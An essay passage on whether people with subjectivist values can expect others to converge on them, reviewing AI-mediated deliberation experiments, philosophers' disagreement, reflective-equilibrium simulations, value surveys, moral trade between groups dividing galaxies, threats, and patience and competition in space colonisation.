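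Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, and their agreement didn't increase. Like the first groups, they knew what the others thought, so a wish to fit in doesn't explain the first result very well. A statement presented as the whole group's view might still put more pressure on people than separate opinions do. The convergence may have little to do with AI, since Tessler and colleagues found a similar shift, in an exploratory analysis, in the rounds where a human mediator had written a better statement than the machine.

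Their most interesting result for a subjectivist comes from an online citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to be representative of the British population. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five there was some evidence that their opinions moved in the same direction. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The evidence for the other three shifts was weaker. Opinion on Brexit didn't move. Because the groups were separate, they can't have moved together simply by persuading one another, though they all lived in one country and used the same mediator, which might also explain the shifts. The researchers checked whether a slant in the machine's statements predicted the shifts, and found no sign of this.

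Participants spent about fifteen minutes on each question and rated their positions again as soon as the session ended, so we don't know whether the changes lasted. They were also discussing policies, which people with different values can support. Someone who wants fewer people in prison out of mercy can agree with someone who wants to save money. People may also endorse a statement as a fair summary of their disagreement. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a follow-up essay, the simulated election, in which the system predicted everyone's rankings and picked the winner, did the most to produce popular statements. A system like this can succeed by finding wording that suits people who still want different things. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a related objection from Volpe, who argues that aiming for consensus may conflict with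 Habermas's own understanding of deliberation.

A more recent classroom exercise had a larger effect on far fewer people. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) describes how twenty participants, in five groups, read about and then discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring. Eight had looked for a job before and twelve had not. The gap between the two sides' average answers fell from 2.59 to 0.60. The reading may explain part of this change, since the first measurement came before it and the last came after the discussion. The researchers also had language models play the participants, starting from what each person thought after the reading. In two versions of this simulation the gap closed about a third as much as it had among the humans, and in another it closed 64% as much. The exercise is too small to tell us much about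 the billions of simulated reflections that Forethought imagines, but it illustrates how a simulated person can start with someone's opinions and still not change her mind when that person would.

### Philosophers who have reflected for decades

An afternoon of discussion involves far less reflection than MacAskill and Moorhouse have in mind when they describe a walk in which people start from the same spot and drift apart. Professional philosophers have done somewhat more. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked philosophers, mainly in English-speaking countries, about many disputed questions, and nearly 1,800 replied. On normative ethics, roughly a third accepted or leaned towards deontology, roughly a third consequentialism, and slightly more than a third virtue ethics, which starts from the character of a good person. If long and careful thought reliably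 brought people to one moral theory, these philosophers should have been more united.

But the survey doesn't show whether these philosophers disagreed even more as students. Philosophers also make their names by defending positions that others reject, so the profession may attract people who enjoy disagreement and reward them for it. And the labels are crude, since two deontologists can disagree about particular cases more often than a deontologist and a consequentialist do.

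Philosophers' judgements may also be less stable than their training suggests. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) gave philosophers, other academics and members of the public a series of moral puzzles in different orders. In one well-known pair, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone either diverts it towards one person or pushes a man into its path. The order of the cases influenced philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's, and it also influenced whether the philosophers later endorsed related general principles. In a 2015 experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other ways of describing the case. This didn't reduce the effect, and philosophers who claimed expertise on the issue were just as susceptible.

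This is an experimental version of Wei Dai's coffee case, where a person's conclusions depend on the order in which she met the arguments. Suppose a student first reads about pushing the man, is repelled, and becomes suspicious of diverting the trolley as well. Her twin first reads about diverting the trolley and decides that saving the greater number is what matters. If each builds a theory on her first verdict, they could end up with different views on population ethics because they read the same cases in a different order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments don't show that this happens, since they looked only at single sittings. Over a career, a philosopher will meet the same cases in many orders, and the effects might cancel out. But nothing in the 2015 results suggests that familiarity with the cases had cancelled them.

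Helton (2024) argues in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect* that disagreement among philosophers need not be a sign of failure. Helton imagines two communities of philosophers, each with thousands of members and a centuries-long tradition. Members of the first agree on nearly all the central questions and argue about details. For example, almost all of them might think that morality is wholly a matter of optimising pleasure, and disagree only about which version of that view is best. Members of the second never settle anything for long. Helton finds it obvious that something has gone wrong in the first community, perhaps because its members are closed-minded, whereas the second might be flourishing, for all we know.

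Helton then argues that either lasting agreement of this kind is a sign that a philosophical community is defective in some way, or our present methods are so inadequate that no amount of work with them could produce philosophical knowledge. She accepts the first option because she finds the second so unappealing. A believer in convergence could answer that the community in lasting agreement may have found the answers, and that it looks dogmatic to us because we have never seen philosophers succeed. Helton considers similar explanations, including that we just distrust communities unlike our own, but thinks there is some reason to take the intuition at face value.

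If Helton is right, the PhilPapers results don't show that anyone has reflected badly. But they would then be a sample of good reflection, and a subjectivist who hoped that others would come to share her values should expect excellent reasoners to go on disagreeing with her for centuries. She might even have to worry if they came to agree. Helton also cites a remark by the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright that academic philosophers take only a very narrow range of views seriously. Hardly any of them argue that we should give up industry and large-scale technology, for example, although the position is coherent. So the survey may understate how far apart people could end up.

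### Reflection in a computer model

Studies of real people don't separate reflection from everything else that affects what they think. Computer models isolate reflection but simplify it drastically. They start from reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting her principles and her particular judgements until they fit together. Philosophers had discussed this process for decades before *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turned it into rules that a computer can follow.

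In their model, a topic is a fixed list of sentences together with the valid arguments that connect them. An agent's commitments are the sentences she accepts. Her theory is a set of principles, drawn from the same list, that is meant to explain her commitments. The model gives each combination of commitments and theory a score:

*Z* = *α*₁ × account + *α*₂ × systematicity + *α*₃ × faithfulness

Account is high when the theory implies all of an agent's commitments and nothing else. Systematicity is high when a few principles have many consequences. Faithfulness is high when the agent has kept the commitments she started with. The overall score is a weighted average of the three. The agent first picks the theory that scores best with her current commitments, then picks the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats the two steps until nothing changes. Beisbart and colleagues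 prove that the score never falls and that the process always ends. If the result has the highest score of any possible combination of theory and commitments, and the theory implies exactly what the agent believes, she is in what they call a full reflective equilibrium.

Suppose an agent believes that a judge must not frame an innocent person to stop rioters from killing five hostages, that a bystander may divert a trolley from five people towards one, and that nobody may push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. The principle that we must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone implies the first and third beliefs but contradicts the second. With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the agent adopts the principle and gives up her belief about diverting the trolley. If she had put more weight on faithfulness to her original beliefs,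 she might have kept this one and looked for a more complicated principle.

Later simulations with the same model tested whether agents who start with different commitments reach the same end point. There were 13,000 topics, each made up of seven sentences, their negations and some randomly generated arguments. For each topic, two agents were given random starting commitments. About half of the 26,000 starting points led to at least one full equilibrium. In 23% of these cases, the same starting point could lead to more than one, because two options tied along the way and the computer chose between them at random. When each agent in a pair had only one possible end point, the two agents reached the same one 27% of the time.

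Exact agreement is a demanding test. A weaker one is whether two agents' commitments could all be true together. Only 7% of the pairs met this test at the start, and 31% did after reflection. In this model, the two agents' final positions were also slightly more similar than their starting ones in most cases, and agents who started closer together tended to finish closer together. This is a small point against MacAskill and Moorhouse's walking analogy.

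The slope seems to come mainly from systematicity, the preference for simple principles with many consequences. When this preference was stronger, more agents ended up with compatible views, since there are fewer such principles to choose from. But the same preference also drove some agents apart. Of the pairs that began with compatible commitments, 17% finished with incompatible ones. In these cases, any theory that could have accommodated both agents was clumsy, and each agent preferred a neater theory that ruled out the other's. Nora and Tom diverged in a similar way, by simplifying their mixed desires in opposite directions.

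Reflection also reduced the number of different positions. In another 30 topics, the simulations tried all 2,186 possible starting points. In the typical topic, 870 of these led to a full equilibrium, and they reached only 22 different equilibria. Reflection limited the combinations of beliefs an agent could end up with, but there was no single belief that it always supported or always eliminated. In every topic, each sentence belonged to at least one equilibrium, and so did its negation.

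These figures probably make agreement look too easy in some respects and too hard in others. All the agents in the main simulations accepted the same arguments and used the same weights, so they could not disagree over free parameters in the idealising process, such as how much to value simplicity. The topics also involved only seven sentences, whereas a serious ethical theory involves far more and gives two people many more points on which to disagree. On the other hand, the agents started from random commitments and never spoke to one another. Real people grow up with similar beliefs and may reconsider when they find that a sensible person disagrees.

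Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, used a different model and got more pessimistic results. Their agents meet cases one at a time, as philosophers do when someone thinks of a new counterexample. Each case has five features, each either present or absent. A principle consists of a central example and a limit on how much a case can differ from it and still fall under the principle. Some cases come with an intuition that the agent should accept or reject them. When an intuition conflicts with her principle, she can ignore the intuition, change the central example, change the limit, or postpone the case. She never revisits a case she has judged.

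Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed the model so that every agent would reach an equilibrium of her own. They then ran communities of ten agents and counted the different equilibria in each community. When the agents started with different principles, the count was usually close to ten. Starting with the same principle lowered the count, but agents with more intuitions diverged more, because each conflict gave them another chance to change their principles in different ways. The communities came close to full agreement only under very favourable conditions, such as when the agents shared a starting principle, resolved conflicts in the same way, ranked the features of cases in the same order of importance, had equally many intuitions, and considered the cases in the same order.

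Much of this difference comes from choices about what to model. An agent who can never reconsider a case is bound to depend heavily on what she saw first, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter count two equilibria as different even if they are nearly the same. They advise against comparing their model directly with the earlier one. Still, real people are unlikely to meet the conditions that brought their agents together. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suggest that when real communities agree, it is probably partly because their members influence one another. That fits Tessler and colleagues' experiment, in which people moved closer together after responding to a joint statement. If so, agreement among people who have talked to each other is weaker evidence of where each would have ended up alone.

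### What societies agree on already

How far reflection brings real people to agree may depend on how similar their values already are. Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse (2019) searched ethnographic records of 60 societies around the world for moral agreement on seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting what others already possess. When the records showed a moral attitude to one of these, it was almost always approval. Most of the seven appeared in most of the societies, and no region was an exception.

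This is good evidence of a shared starting point. Many of these societies had little to do with one another, so a single powerful state can't have imposed the same morals on all of them. The result also fits David Wong's view that every human morality has to help people cooperate. But the researchers used their own theory of what helps people cooperate to choose which behaviour to look for. They didn't ask how each society ranks the seven when they conflict, as when a judge has to choose between helping his brother and dividing an inheritance fairly. Two societies could approve of all seven and still disagree about most hard cases. The records also don't show what anyone would think after further reflection, or about beings with whom nobody needs to cooperate.

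The best source on changes over time is the World Values Survey, which has collected data on people's values in a growing number of countries since 1981. Forethought cites it for two broad trends. As societies industrialise, they tend to move from traditional to more secular values. As their economies come to depend more on knowledge than on factories, people tend to put less emphasis on survival and more on self-expression, which includes tolerance and personal choice. If every society followed this path, their values would presumably end up alike.

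However, Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev (2024) analysed the survey's results for 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that the countries' values had moved apart. The gap grew most on tolerance and self-expression, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Countries with similar incomes tended to have similar values throughout the period, but a country's location became a better guide to its values over time, as neighbours grew more alike.

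Both findings can be true. Suppose that on some scale of tolerance one country rises from 40 to 80 while another rises from 30 to 40. They have moved in the same direction, but the gap between them has grown from 10 points to 40. Someone who expects convergence can say that the second country will catch up, much as some poor countries have caught up economically after falling behind for a century. Forty years of data can't rule that out. They do rule out the simpler story in which more trade, travel and education have been steadily bringing the world's values together. (The survey also records what people tell an interviewer, which may differ from what they value.)

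### Why did some values spread?

Over a longer period, there has clearly been some convergence. Slavery was once legal in much of the world and is now illegal almost everywhere. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even most non-democracies now pretend to be democratic, which would have looked bizarre two hundred years ago. How much this should reassure a subjectivist depends on why the convergence happened.

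Huemer's explanation was insight. If people rejected slavery because they came to understand something about it, they might come to understand other things too. His explanation would be much stronger if societies with little contact had independently reached the same conclusions as they became better educated. But Jackson and Medvedev found that values grew more alike within regions and less alike between them. We would not expect this if educated people everywhere were discovering the same truths, and it is easier to explain by neighbours influencing one another. Insight may still have played a part, since many opponents of slavery offered arguments, and some of the people they convinced gave up something valuable.

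The economic explanation fits the survey results better, because rich countries resemble one another and their values have tended to change as they industrialised. But it can't explain everything, because location has become more important. The economic explanation also makes the future hard to predict. If wealth itself makes people tolerant, a much richer world may be more tolerant still. But if tolerance spread because a modern economy needs educated and independent workers, it may not outlast the need for human labour.

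Another possibility is that liberal values spread in one large wave, which succeeded partly by luck. Forethought suggests that modern values might be less individualistic if the industrial revolution had started in China, and much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. We can't rerun history to check, but this explanation fits the survey fairly well, since these values are strongest in the countries where the wave began and have often spread only partway elsewhere. If it is right, similar values in many countries count as roughly one piece of evidence, because they share an origin.

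Pressure to conform explains some cases very well, such as the Mormons giving up polygamy. It is also the most natural explanation for why dictators hold elections, since they seem to want the reputation of a democracy without the risk of losing power. It works less well where people keep a value after the pressure has gone. A trade partner can make a government sign a treaty, but it is harder to see how it could make millions of people tell an interviewer in private that they would be happy to have neighbours of another religion.

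These explanations are compatible, and the evidence doesn't show exactly how much each contributed. A country may adopt a law under pressure, then find that it suits a modern economy, and its philosophers may discover good arguments for it. But of the four, only insight gives much reason to expect people to keep converging through reflection, and it has the least support from the surveys. The others depend on who happens to be rich or powerful, and on what their economies need.

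MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people today got their values from the same history they are judging, so it is unsurprising that they approve of where it led. A realist should worry that this makes her overrate past progress. A subjectivist needn't think she is mistaken to judge history by her own values, but she should notice that history moved towards those values partly because it shaped them. That movement gives her no reason to think that people born in a thousand years will agree with her.

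Leila, who wanted to fill a thousand star systems with happy people, may also find that the world has moved away from her values in ways few people mention. MacAskill and Moorhouse list several changes that a total utilitarian might regret, including factory farming, rising imprisonment and smaller families. They say that if American women had kept having at least four children each, the United States would now have over a billion people, and most of the additional people would presumably have been glad to be alive. Birth rates have fallen in nearly every country that has grown rich, whatever its religion or form of government. This is one of the clearest examples of convergence in modern history, and Leila would have to count it as a loss.

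## Could different values still lead to similar outcomes?

Leila doesn't need anyone to share her wish for a thousand settled star systems if she can offer the people who control them something they want more. Outcomes would then converge even though values had not. MacAskill and Moorhouse put most of their hope in such trades. People might also produce what she values while pursuing something else.

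### Trading across a moral disagreement

The idea of moral trade comes from Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015). In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about the suffering of farm animals, and she gives about $100 a year to charities that fight poverty. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to such charities and eats meat, because he doesn't think that animals matter morally. Neither persuades the other to change their values, but they agree that Paul will give up meat and Victoria will give 1% of her income to the poor. If she earns $50,000, that is $400 more than before. Paul thinks the extra money easily justifies changing his diet, and Victoria has roughly doubled what she does for animals.

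In the strict sense, moral trade is an exchange that makes the world better according to both parties' differing moral views. Ord also counts deals in which only one side has a moral motive, as when someone who morally objects to eating meat pays a stranger to stop.

People with opposing values can still benefit from trade. Suppose Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher $1,000 to a gun control charity. If the charities are equally effective, the gifts cancel out, so both donors would do better to send their money to Oxfam, which they both support. The deal can still work if they disagree somewhat about the facts. If each thinks their own side's lobbyists are twice as effective as the other side's, each will regard the two donations as equivalent to $500 for their own cause. Each should then prefer $2,000 for Oxfam as long as a dollar to Oxfam does more than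 a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own lobbyists.

Sometimes no single plan is better for both parties than working alone. Two people with different projects might achieve much more by working together, although each would rather work alone than join the other's project. Suppose each gives a value of 1 to working alone, 3 to teamwork on their own project and 0.8 to teamwork on the other's. If they flip a coin to decide which project to work on together, each can expect 1.9, which is more than either would get by working alone.

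### Dividing the galaxies

Forethought applies the same idea to space. Most people want a common-sense utopia and would be almost fully satisfied with one that filled the Milky Way. A smaller group of total utilitarians wants as much happiness as possible, wherever it is. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other galaxy within reach, each group gets nearly everything it wants.

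How much they gain from a deal depends on what would happen without one. Suppose they would fight over all 20 billion galaxies, with each side having an even chance of winning everything and neither seeing any value in what the other built. Suppose also that the Milky Way alone gives the common-sense group 99.9% of the value it could get from the whole universe. The last two rows replace that group with one that wants to fill every galaxy with something the utilitarians consider worthless.

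| Group | Expected value without a deal | Value after a deal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common-sense group (bounded view) | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| Utilitarians facing the common-sense group | 0.5 | 0.99999999995 |
| Utilitarians facing a second linear group | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second linear group | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The linear groups can only split the galaxies in half, and each group values half the galaxies exactly as much as an even chance of getting them all. But a split would still save whatever a fight would have destroyed. If a fight would ruin a tenth of the galaxies, each group could expect to get 45% of them by fighting, compared with 50% from the split.

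A minority can do very well against a group with a bounded view. If the utilitarians had only a 1% chance of winning, the common-sense group would expect 0.99 from a fight and should still accept the Milky Way, which is worth 0.999. The utilitarians' expected value would then rise from 0.01 to almost 1. But if their chance of winning were one in 10,000, the common-sense group would expect 0.9999 and would need a better offer. Other galaxies are worth so little to that group that a few thousand more might not be enough, so the utilitarians might have to offer something different, such as help defending the Milky Way.

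People could exploit other differences. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that some groups may want particular places, such as beautiful nebulae or the solar system, while others just want matter and energy. Groups may also differ in how soon they want their goods, and some may be happy to wait a billion years. A cautious group could take the nearby galaxies and leave a bolder one to gamble on distant galaxies that aliens may already have settled.

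### Goods that serve two views at once

Two linear groups can do better than splitting their resources if they find a hybrid good, something they both value highly. In the earlier example of the hedonist and the preference satisfactionist, engineers could use a given amount of energy to build minds that produced 1,000 units of one good but only 10 of the other. If each controls half the energy and builds her favourite minds, each gets an average of 505 units of what she values. If the engineers can design a third kind of mind that produces 900 units of both goods, the two should agree to build only that kind. But if the best such design produces only 400 of each, they should split the energy instead.

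In Forethought's example, hedonists and people who care mainly about wisdom might create beings that are both very blissful and very wise. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that many linear groups will find such designs. A mind built to get the most bliss from each unit of energy has no energy left for wisdom, so any compromise might be far from the best by either standard.

A subjectivist may even find it harder to trade with people whose values are similar to hers than with people whose values are very different. For example, Annie and Bob both think worship is the most important activity in the world, but they worship different gods. Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie could let Claudia have the forests in exchange for more temples, but Annie and Bob want the same temples, which can't be used to worship both gods at once.

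If trade does little for linear views, the success of someone who holds one will depend mostly on how much she controls at the start. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that few people today have linear preferences about the cosmos, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. Reflection and great wealth could give many others linear preferences too. Their rough guess is that altruists will be ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the whole population. So if one person in a thousand were an altruist of the relevant kind, they would make up about one in a hundred of the people competing for distant galaxies. A subjectivist might share her exact values with only a few of those altruists.

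### What could prevent good deals

Ord thinks that lack of trust is the main practical obstacle to moral trade. Victoria needs to know that Paul isn't secretly eating bacon, and that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway, which he may not know himself. Better technology should make it easier to check whether Paul is keeping his promise. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make contracts that nobody can break, and to find good deals that people would have missed.

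The other problem may remain, because a contract can't establish what someone would have done without it. The common-sense group could claim it had always planned to settle the other galaxies, just to get more in return for staying at home.

Concentrated power is a different kind of obstacle, because people without power have nothing to bargain with. Suppose one person in a thousand shares a subjectivist's values. If a million people chosen at random decide the future, about a thousand of them will share her values. If only twelve people decide, the chance that any of them will is about 1.2%. She should therefore be troubled by most distributions of power that would trouble a supporter of democracy, even if the people in power are kind and clever.

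Majorities can also block trades by banning something they don't care about but a minority values enormously. They would often benefit from selling the minority permission instead, but some people vote to show which side they are on rather than for what benefits them. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary by MacAskill, compares this to rich countries' bans on MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might see as bans on the best goods money can buy.

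The timing of a deal also matters. People who are not yet rich may happily give up distant galaxies for health, comfort and security. Once they have these, they may start to want galaxies, and then the utilitarians will have little to offer them.

A deal that pleases both parties can still make the world worse by someone else's standards. Leila might persuade a mining company to help her settle the region that Piet wanted to keep as wilderness. Ord thinks such harms are very unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all moral views trade, because many deals also help outsiders. That is reasonable for views that many traders hold, but less so for Piet's if hardly anyone else cares about wilderness.

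### Threats

In an ordinary trade, either party can refuse and be no worse off than if they had never met, but a threat removes that option. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice commits to mistreating large numbers of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he agrees, he loses resources to projects he may consider worthless. If he refuses, Alice carries out the threat. Bob would prefer a world without Alice to either result.

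Threats that people carry out can easily outweigh what everyone gains from trade. Suppose Bob gets exactly what he wants from 99% of all resources, and the other 1% goes into carrying out threats against his values. If a unit of resources can do as much harm as good, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 to him. If it can do a hundred times as much harm, the future is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so he would rather nothing existed. Harm could outweigh good in this way for people who think suffering matters much more than happiness. It could also do so for others if terrible things turn out to take far fewer resources to produce than wonderful ones.

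Even a subjectivist with a bounded view might lose most of the value of a nearly perfect universe to one terrible star system if she counts good and bad separately, and a successful threat could produce many such systems. She may be at a further disadvantage if people with her values refuse to threaten anyone, because others can then extort resources from them without being extorted in return.

A legal system could try to forbid threats, but MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that different groups would agree to such a system, or that it would last if they did. It would also have to distinguish threats from offers. Ord worries that a man who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that someone will pay him to stop. If he would have eaten it anyway, his offer to stop is honest trade, but if he eats it only to get paid, he is making a small threat. Ord thinks it is hard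 to establish what he would otherwise have done.

Ord isn't very worried that people will behave worse in order to be paid to stop, because others can stop offering to pay if their offers make things worse. That works against a man who eats a little more meat to attract payment, but it may not work against someone who has already committed to carrying out a threat whatever happens.

If people can prevent destructive threats, MacAskill and Moorhouse think trade could produce a mostly great future on most bounded views, leaving linear views as the main exception. If people can't prevent them, the future is likely to be mostly great only on views that put a ceiling on value, subtract bad from good before applying the ceiling, and don't give bad things much more weight than good ones. These conclusions are tentative, and MacAskill and Moorhouse say that they haven't studied threats in depth and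 that little public writing exists on the subject, partly because discussing threats might encourage people to make them.

### Goods that people want as means

Whatever people want, they will probably need knowledge, large-scale engineering and complicated systems to get it. A subjectivist who values any of these for its own sake can therefore expect others to produce a good deal of it without any bargaining, even if they value it only as a means.

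Agents who seek knowledge only because it is useful will stop when it no longer is. In Forethought's comparison, Alice wants to own as many books as possible, while Bob buys books because being well read is useful to him. Alice will end up with far more books, including many she will never open. Similarly, a civilisation that wants better starships will study materials and engines, but it has no reason to work out the life history of every extinct beetle. It might leave most of the universe unstudied, which would be a loss to someone who thinks all knowledge is valuable.

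The tools that people use may also be bad in themselves. If the cheapest way to run a factory involves minds that suffer, the factory could produce much misery along with its complexity and engineering. And some goods, such as untouched wilderness, aren't very useful as means to anything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that goods people want as means might make the future very good in absolute terms, but they think a mostly great future is too narrow a target to reach this way.

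### When self-interest serves everyone

Self-interest may look more promising, because it has already made the world much richer. Adam Smith observed that butchers and bakers provide our dinner to serve their own interests. Hardly any of them were trying to enrich humanity, but they did so by trading. Perhaps people who each pursue a good life for themselves could likewise produce a world full of good lives.

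Forethought describes the assumptions under which this would work best. Suppose the value of the world is the total welfare in it, and having a good experience convinces people that the experience is good. Selfish people who tried many experiences would then discover the best ones and seek more of them. Their world might closely resemble one that devoted hedonists would design.

But people may be unable to have the best experiences without becoming someone else, just as a bat can't know what it is like to be human while remaining a bat. In that case, a selfish person would have no reason to pursue those experiences, since somebody else would enjoy them. She would also have little reason to create happy strangers in distant galaxies, and might have good reason to create miserable servants.

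In his 2013 post *Why might the future be good?*, Paul Christiano puts particular weight on the creation of new people. He thinks altruists would be responsible for most of the future's value even if they controlled only 1% of its resources. Self-interested people may make good lives for themselves, but they have little incentive to create large populations or to ensure that new minds can enjoy life. Christiano imagines a future in which almost all resources support machines that feel nothing, or minds that desperately want to survive and never feel joy. His estimate reflects his own roughly linear values. Someone with a bounded view might be content with what selfish people built for themselves.

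### Will wealth make people generous?

Great wealth could make a mildly altruistic person generous. Suppose Omar gets ln(*s*) units of satisfaction from spending *s* dollars a year on himself and *g*/1,000,000 units from giving *g* dollars away. An extra dollar adds about 1/*s* units if he spends it on himself and 1/1,000,000 if he gives it away, so he keeps the first million dollars and gives away the rest. He gives nothing on an income of $50,000 but 99.9% of an income of $1 billion, although his concern for others is the same. A selfish desire that stayed strong however much he spent could prevent this generosity.

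Suppose he also wants shrines to himself, and gets *h*/500,000 units of satisfaction from spending *h* dollars on them. Each dollar spent on shrines is worth twice as much to him as a dollar given away. He will keep half a million for ordinary comforts, spend the rest on shrines, and give nothing, no matter how rich he becomes. A very rich person's spending depends on which of his desires weaken least as he spends more on them. MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention people who would like twice as many years of bliss, or as many blissful copies of themselves as possible. Others might compete over who had the larger collection of galactic art, and neither side would ever have enough.

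Billionaires' giving suggests that much greater wealth might not make people much more generous. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would produce $800 billion a year at a 5% real return. Billionaires give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that income. The comparison is rough, because some keep shares to control a company and may leave them to charity when they die. We also can't be sure that people a million times richer would behave as billionaires do.

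### Will patient people inherit the future?

Christiano bases his optimism on patience rather than wealth. He argues that anyone who cares about the distant future, for whatever reason, has an incentive to survive and gather resources now. An altruist who wants to fill the universe with happy people will compete with egoists for resources first and spend them on that goal later. He therefore disputes the common assumption that competition will eventually eliminate altruism and leave only those who care about themselves.

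A patient group can come to own most of the world's wealth even if it starts with very little. Suppose the group starts with 0.1% and reinvests everything, so its wealth grows at 5% a year while everyone else's grows at 3%. After 500 years, the group will own about 94% of the total.

Patience helps egoists as much as altruists, though, and altruists who give money away can fall behind. If altruists gave enough to the poor each year to reduce the growth of their wealth to 4%, a family that started with the same wealth and saved everything to build monuments to its ancestors would be about 120 times as rich as the altruists after 500 years. To keep up, the altruists would have to ignore people who needed help in the meantime. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that this process takes time, so it may have little effect if people make the most important decisions about the future soon.

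Christiano says patient values haven't already become dominant because people can't reliably pass on their values. Children grow up with values of their own, and a charitable foundation gradually comes to reflect the values of the staff it hires. Machines might let people pass on their values intact, and selection could then favour patient people.

His argument also depends on patient people wanting something good. He expects humanity's long-term preferences, after successful bargaining, to produce a future perhaps 10 times worse by his standards than one based on his own values, and probably not 1,000 times worse. He says people tend to be most high-minded when they think about the far future, and few want a large fraction of civilisation's resources for themselves. Even someone who cares mainly about her own nation wants people to flourish, which he considers only a modest distortion of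 wanting everyone to flourish.

He admits that his evidence comes mostly from academics and other intellectuals. The distortion might also be much larger than he thinks. Suppose people insisted on living as biological humans, when digital minds could live equally good lives on a thousandth of the energy. Someone who counted both kinds of life equally would think that these people were wasting 99.9% of the energy they used.

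One reader replied that Christiano was assuming people would soon build machines with stable, altruistic values, and that these machines could compete with others that lacked such constraints. Christiano agreed that values might change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence and that he hadn't addressed this. He thought people would probably manage it, but put his confidence above 50% rather than at 90%. The reader still worried that a machine built to preserve its values might be too inefficient to survive.

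### The race to the stars

Carl Shulman's post *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012) tests whether the same optimism holds in a race for territory. He imagines two civilisations that start colonising an empty universe from nearby places at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into homes for people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. It seems the Locusts should win, since they don't divert any resources to happiness.

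Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians can expand almost as fast as the Locusts if they put off producing welfare until there is nowhere left to settle. Their probes would need an extra instruction to do this. A probe already has to carry fuel, engines, factories and an enormous store of information, so the extra instruction might slow it by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind the Locusts, which is less than the difference a single meteorite could make.

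The expansion of the universe puts all but the nearest few billion light-years out of reach, so the race ends before this delay can matter. In an endless universe, even a delay like this would eventually be decisive. Once the Locusts had travelled a trillion trillion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light-years behind and surrounded. Shulman adds that error-correcting codes should protect the instruction from the kind of mutation that drives biological evolution. If the two civilisations each ended up with half the universe and wasted nothing, the result would be half as good as a universe run entirely by Eudaimonians.

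One commenter objected that the plan needs great foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming patience into a probe is easier than finding it in a person. Another commenter asked whether the Eudaimonians could defend the systems they had settled, or would have to spend everything on weapons. Shulman thought interstellar distances were so large that the Eudaimonians could at least use up a system's resources before an attacker took it. The same commenter asked who would pay to send happiness to distant stars, and Shulman answered that it would be even harder to win support for expansion for its own sake.

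The most revealing question for a subjectivist came from another commenter, who asked which side would win if the Eudaimonians had to race utilitarians who wanted to convert all matter into pure bliss. Shulman's argument gives no reason to expect either side to win, because any civilisation can send its aims along as a small set of instructions, whether it wants to create happy families or make helium. A subjectivist can therefore conclude that her values could survive competition, but she can't conclude that competition will spread them.

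### Causing harm without wanting to

Even if people don't produce what a subjectivist values, they may have no wish to produce what she hates. *On the prospects of longtermism* (Persson and Savulescu, 2024) discusses an argument of this kind from MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. MacAskill says that people sometimes do good things just because they are good, but rarely do bad things just because they are bad. Most atrocities have been side effects, or means to something like power. He concludes that the best possible futures are much more likely than the worst, because some people would aim for the best and almost nobody for the worst.

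The post *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* claims that people are generally lazy, not evil, and tolerate suffering as a side effect of saving effort. For example, around ten billion farmed land animals die for food in the United States each year, although few people who eat them want them to suffer. The most efficient technologies don't seem to involve suffering, so it should decline as better technology, such as cheap meat grown without animals, makes it easier to avoid. But if the most efficient worker turned out to be a mind driven by something like pain, laziness would increase suffering.

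Persson and Savulescu grant that people rarely harm others as an end, but argue that harming is much easier than benefiting. Almost anyone with a car could kill many people today by driving into a crowd, while very few could save as many lives. Living bodies and ecosystems depend on many parts working together, so damaging one can ruin the whole. A good life needs constant upkeep, whereas death is permanent. People also favour themselves and those close to them, so they are likely to harm strangers to gain smaller benefits. Mistakes are also much more likely to cause a disaster than a paradise.

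They also object to MacAskill's comparison because, even if the best futures are much more likely than the worst, a moderately bad future might be more likely than either. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, an even more pessimistic essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives about a 70% chance that space colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it reduced. But that estimate leaves out happiness and any improvement that compromise might bring, so someone could accept it and still expect the future to be good overall.

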